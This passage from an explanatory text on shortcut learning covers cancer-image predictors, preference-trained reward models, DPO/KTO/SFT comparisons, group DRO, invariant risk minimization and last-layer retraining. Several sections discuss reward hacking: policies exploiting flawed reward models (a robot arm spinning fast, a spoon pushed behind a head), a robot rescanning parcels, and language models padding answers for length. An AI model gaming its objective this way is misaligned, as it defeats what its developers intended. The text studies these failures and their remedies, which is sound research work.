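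This account defines a shortcut by where it fails, which sometimes gives a different result from defining it by the feature it uses. Geirhos and colleagues show that standard networks classify a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. Texture is a real property of an animal, so it is not irrelevant in the way a brake light is, and neither is a car's own speed.

### Cancer images

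In a large medical example published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2026, Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and colleagues examined deep learning systems that predict a tumour's molecular features from microscope images. The data covered 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026).

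Mutations in the gene BRAF often occur together with microsatellite instability (MSI), another molecular feature of tumours. A network can therefore predict the mutation by detecting signs of MSI. In an invented example, 140 of 200 patients with MSI have the mutation, compared with 40 of 800 without MSI. Predicting the mutation for all patients with MSI, and only for patients with MSI, is right for 900 of the 1,000 patients. But this rule gives every patient within a group the same prediction, so it can't separate those who have the mutation from those who don't.

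Dawood and colleagues made this kind of comparison on real patients and found that accuracy fell substantially within subgroups. The University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* reports that for some predictions the systems scored just over 80%, against about 75% for a model using only the tumour grade that pathologists already assign. The drop within subgroups shows that the systems depended on related features, though they may also have detected some effects of the mutation itself.

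The comparison with tumour grade has a close parallel in driving, where a simple network using only the car's own state could perform about as well as elaborate planners in open-loop tests. In both cases, testing a model that uses only the suspected cue shows how much of a high score that cue could explain.

### Shortcuts in reward models

A reward model is a network that scores behaviour in place of a human. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models on comparisons between pairs of trajectories. They used the standard formula

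P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))],

where r is the sum of the rewards that the model gives to the steps of a trajectory. The comparisons came from a known true reward, so the researchers could check the result. For each of three simulated tasks, they trained a reward model on 52,326 comparisons and then trained a robot policy by reinforcement learning to maximise the model's score. The tasks were reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon and scratching an itch on a person's arm. These are the results in per cent:

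| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success, policy trained on reward model | Success, policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6 | 10.0 | 82.7 |
| Feeding | 97.6 | 60.3 | 99.0 |
| Scratching | 92.8 | 1.3 | 97.0 |

The reward model consistently scored the failing policy trained on it above the successful one. In the reaching task, the failing policy received 45.0 points and the successful one 3.4. Reinforcement learning had therefore succeeded in maximising the learned reward, but that reward did not correctly measure success at the task.

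The reaching arm learned to spin very fast. In the training data, high joint speed correlated slightly with high reward, so the model gave speed a small positive weight. This hardly mattered at the speeds in the data, but the arm could spin much faster, and at those speeds spinning earned more predicted reward than reaching the target. Removing all the irrelevant inputs, including joint speed, greatly improved performance.

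Removing irrelevant inputs did not help with feeding, because the misleading input was the spoon's position, which the task depends on. Most recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front, and the model learned to reward a smaller signed distance instead of a smaller absolute distance. Let d be the distance in centimetres from the mouth to the spoon, positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it. From d = 30 down to d = 0, the rewards −d and −|d| are identical. At d = −20, the true reward −|d| is −20, but the learned reward −d is +20. The robot therefore moved the spoon toward the head and even behind it. A reward model can thus use the right feature and still learn a rule that holds only for the recorded behaviour.

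Hiding the food from the reward model also caused policies to fail. They succeeded in 4.0% of attempts, compared with 97.3% when the reward model could observe every relevant feature. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded in 99.0% of attempts without observing the food, so the reward model needed information that the policy did not. The 97.3% is far above the 60.3% in the table, so the outcome in this task also depended heavily on details of the set-up.

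Accuracy on comparisons was a poor predictor of policy quality throughout. Reward models trained on preferences with some kinds of simulated human error predicted preferences at least as accurately as a model trained on error-free preferences, but produced far worse policies. Tien and colleagues also tried penalising policies for leaving the range of behaviour in the training data, but performance fell further because the policy learned to exploit the penalty term too.

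### How a planner inherits the error

A planner that uses a learned scorer to choose among candidate trajectories can inherit the same kind of error without any reinforcement learning. Suppose the scorer ranks 1,000 candidates correctly, except that it gives the worst one the highest score. Only 999 of the 499,500 pairs of candidates are then in the wrong order, so the scorer is 99.8% accurate on pairs, but the planner still picks the worst trajectory. Choosing the highest score favors candidates that the scorer overrates, whether the choice is made during training or by the planner itself.

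In language models, the best-known cue of this kind is length. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which models trained on preferences learned only to write longer responses. If people tend to prefer longer answers because they contain more useful detail, a reward model can learn to reward length itself, and a language model can add words more easily than useful detail. An agent that writes out its plans could learn to make them longer for the same reason.

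### Does the training method matter?

Shuieh and colleagues compared three ways of fine-tuning a language model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to imitate good responses. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) learns from pairs of good and bad responses without a separate reward model. Its loss is the logistic loss from the earlier worked example, with the margin

β × [log(π(good) / π₀(good)) − log(π(bad) / π₀(bad))].

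Here π is the model's probability of writing a response, π₀ is that probability before fine-tuning, and β sets the scale. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) uses responses labelled individually as good or bad.

The researchers built nine datasets, each with a planted correlation in either 10% or 90% of the examples. In one, correct answers to questions about a document contained an irrelevant date. In another, the correct answers to math problems were all between 1 and 5. They trained Llama models of three sizes with each method, which gave 162 models.

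DPO and KTO did better than SFT on mathematics at both levels of contamination. SFT did better on several document tasks, with accuracy of about 40–48% compared with 30–34% for the other two. Shuieh and colleagues suspect that imitating whole answers makes a model attend to the document, while preference training can overemphasise whatever distinguishes good responses from bad ones. Raising the contamination to 90% often lowered accuracy, but in some settings accuracy changed little or even rose.

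These results don't support treating any one method as a general defence. They also measure only accuracy, not how much each model relied on the planted cue. Adding the cue to otherwise unchanged questions, as Yang and colleagues did for web search, would test that directly.

### What changes when a system acts

Classifiers, reward models and planners learn shortcuts for the same reasons, and ordinary held-out tests miss these shortcuts in the same way, but a planner's mistakes have different consequences.

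A classifier that is wrong 1% of the time mislabels about one image in 100. Suppose a planner has a 1% chance of making its first mistake at each step and can't recover afterwards. In a run of 100 steps, it will spend about 37 steps off course on average. Real planners often recover from some mistakes, so this is a pessimistic case. But a shortcut can be worse than a random error, because the planner may repeat it at every important decision, as a planner using the brake-light rule does at every stop.

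Acting can also remove correlations from a planner's training data, unless they are fixed in the environment. In reinforcement learning, for example, a planner can find that copying its previous action earns less reward. A classifier gets no such corrective examples from its mistakes unless someone collects them.

Third, a planner can pursue a proxy competently. A classifier that mistakes grass for a cow gives one wrong label, whereas the robot arm in the reaching task kept finding ways to spin faster because its policy had learned to increase the reward model's score.

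### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a system earns a high score on its stated objective in a way its designers did not want. Suppose developers reward a delivery robot for each scan it makes in the parcel room, and it scans the same parcel a hundred times. The robot has learned exactly what the developers rewarded. It can do this even in the building where it was trained, because reward hacking does not require a correlation from the training data to fail.

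The robot that delivers parcels to a red door has a different problem. Its developers gave it a correct reward for bringing parcels to the parcel room, and when the red door is somewhere else, it no longer earns that reward. One way to distinguish the two failures is therefore to apply the training reward to the unwanted behaviour:

| Failure | Score on the training reward | Score on the intended task |
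|---|---|---|
| Planner pursues a proxy goal despite a correct reward | Low | Low |
| Planner exploits a badly written reward | High | Low |
| Planner exploits a shortcut in a reward model | High | Low |

The last case involves both problems, because the reward model takes a shortcut and the planner then hacks the reward model. Tien and colleagues contrast this with goal misgeneralization, where reinforcement learning produces the wrong behaviour even though training always supplies the true reward.

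The distinction affects the remedy. Moving the red door during training would help the robot that follows it, but the robot that scans parcels repeatedly needs a different reward. A reward model must be trained on comparisons that include the strange behaviour, such as spinning, that policies trained with it discover. Tien and colleagues therefore recommend collecting preferences repeatedly as the policy changes, though they explored this only in a preliminary way.

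### Is goal misgeneralization just causal confusion?

Some researchers think causal confusion directly causes goal misgeneralization. On this view, the CoinRun agent treated moving right as the cause of its reward because the two always went together, just as an imitator treats the brake light as the cause of braking. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes goal misgeneralization and complete failure to learn goal-directed behaviour as two possible results of causal confusion. The remedies support this view, because randomising the coin's position and showing an imitator cases in which the brake light and the correct action differ both work by breaking a misleading correlation.

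One objection is that knowing a system is causally confused isn't enough to predict what it will do when the correlation breaks. A car that follows the brake-light rule fails to stop, while a robot that has learned to seek red doors can plan a new route to one, and only the robot fits the definition of goal misgeneralization.

The other objection is that a proxy need not be spurious. In Langosco and colleagues' game with keys and chests, collecting keys helps to cause reward, and the agent's only error was to collect too many. The search for masks would hide a spurious feature from the agent, but hiding the keys would make the task impossible. The agent that collected shields after the monsters had gone is a similar case.

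One could reply that these agents also misunderstood a causal relationship, because they didn't learn when keys and shields are useful. Tien and colleagues include such cases in their account of reward models, in which a feature may be causal in one context but not in another. But if causal confusion includes every failure to learn when a cause matters, the term covers a large share of generalisation errors and does little to explain any one of them.

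The narrower meaning of "causal confusion" is more useful. In this sense, causal confusion explains how some proxy goals arise, including the red door, but not the excess keys. It can also occur without any goal, so the two terms are not interchangeable.

### Training for the worst group

Waterbirds is the standard test for methods meant to stop classifiers from relying on shortcuts. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by pasting photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto pictures of land or water, which gives four groups of images. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, so average accuracy is a poor measure of accuracy on this group.

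Sagawa and colleagues trained networks with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss:

minimise over θ [maximum over groups g (average loss on group g)],

where θ stands for the network's weights. They compared it with ordinary training on Waterbirds, with these accuracies in per cent:

| Set-up | Average, ordinary | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, group DRO |
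|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Training stopped early | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |

In the standard set-up, ordinary training and group DRO both fit every training image, so the loss was close to zero in every group and group DRO had little to improve. It still gained 17 points on Waterbirds but nothing on a second image dataset, CelebA. A strong penalty or early stopping prevents the network from memorising the rare images, so under group DRO it has to learn a rule that works for them. The same measures made ordinary training much worse, because it fit the common images at the expense of the rare ones.

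The recording with ten stops shows how this could work for a planner. Its frames fall into four groups: 790 with neither braking nor the light, 190 with both, ten in which the driver has just started braking, and ten in which the driver has just stopped braking. The brake-light rule is always right in the two large groups and always wrong in the two small ones. Suppose another planner brakes in response to pedestrians and errs in 10% of the frames in every group. Its average error is higher than the brake-light rule's (10% compared with 2%), but its worst-group error is lower (10% compared with 100%), so group DRO would choose it.

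Here the group labels take no extra work, because the log records the brake and the light. Labelling the weather, the background or a building beside the road would take more work, and the number of groups grows quickly with each added cue. Ten cues that are each present or absent, combined with four manoeuvres, make 4,096 groups. Missing labels can also make group DRO less accurate. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) reports that ordinary training reached 60% accuracy on the Waterbirds minority groups, and that group DRO with only some of the labels did no better. A version trained for the least favourable assignment of the missing labels scored 21 points higher than group DRO with partial labels, but 18 points below the 83% that group DRO reached with all of them.

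Some groups may also be impossible to do well on. If a parked van hides pedestrians from the camera, no planner can predict the driver's braking from the image, and group DRO will keep giving those frames extra weight. Minimax-regret training avoids this in reinforcement learning by comparing a policy with the best achievable one.

Group DRO's main limitation for planners is that it protects only against new mixtures of the groups in the training data. It can't increase the weight of a group with no examples, such as parcel sorting in front of a white wall. If a planner misses its first chance to brake, it reaches a situation the expert never got into, with a pedestrian close ahead, the car still moving and the brake light off. Reweighting the expert's frames can't add that case, so the planner would also need corrective examples like those DAgger collects.

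### Looking for a rule that holds everywhere

Invariant risk minimization doesn't need a label for the spurious feature. It needs data from several environments and looks for a rule whose scores are well calibrated in all of them at once. The practical version minimises

sum over environments e of [R_e(f) + λ × (dR_e(c × f)/dc at c = 1)²],

where f gives the scores, R_e is the average loss in environment e, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The derivative shows whether multiplying every score by a constant c would reduce the loss in that environment. If it would, the rule is too confident or not confident enough there.

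Suppose the causal feature indicates the right action in 80% of cases in each of two cities, while a spurious feature does so in 95% of cases in one city and 85% in the other. Ordinary training on equal amounts of data from both cities favours the spurious feature, which is right 90% of the time overall. With logistic loss, the best score for a feature that is right with probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). This is 1.39 in both cities for the causal feature, so the penalty can be zero. The best score for the spurious feature is 2.94 in one city and 1.73 in the other. Because no single score is best in both, relying on this feature incurs a penalty, and a large enough penalty weight λ makes the causal feature the better choice.

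If the spurious feature predicted correctly 95% of the time in both cities, the penalty would no longer discourage the model from using it, just as the invariance test on SpurGen failed to detect the mailboxes. The same problem arises for planners when every laboratory or game level has the same layout.

The method is more promising for planners that copy the previous action. Drivers change actions more often in a city centre than on a motorway, so the correlation between successive actions varies in strength between recordings. A rule that holds in both settings might also hold once the planner acts for itself, although all the training data come from the expert. But the correct rule must also stay the same across environments. If drivers in one city brake earlier for reasons the recording doesn't capture, even a rule based on the causal feature will incur the penalty. Ovinnikov and Buhmann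 have used causal invariance to regularise adversarial imitation learning, so the principle can be adapted to systems that act.

### Retraining the last layer

Last-layer retraining assumes that a network has already learned the causal feature but gives it too little weight. Developers keep everything except the final layer fixed and fit new final weights w to a small dataset with equal numbers from each group:

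minimise over w [average loss of w · φ(x) on the balanced data + λ × size of w].

Here φ(x) is the activations the rest of the network produces for input x. Fitting one layer is quick, and the balanced dataset can be much smaller than the original training set.

Retraining only the last layer could work for a planner if its activations contain the information it needs. π0.5's attention followed objects to their new positions even when the arm went to the old ones, so its activations did contain useful information. If Trinh and colleagues are right that the CoinRun agent's activations contain nothing about the coin, new final weights could not make it go to the coin. Many robot policies also generate movements through several layers and repeated steps, so changing the last layer alone may not be enough to redirect them.

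The balanced data also have to resemble the data the system will encounter in use. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested methods after changing the images within the rare groups. On handwritten digits with misleading colours, last-layer retraining became substantially worse. On Waterbirds, where the change affected which species appeared in the rare group, the accuracy of another method, PDE, fell by about 34.7%. For a driving planner, the rare group might only show drivers starting to brake for pedestrians. Using equal numbers of frames from each group would not add examples of braking for cyclists, which the planner will also have to do.
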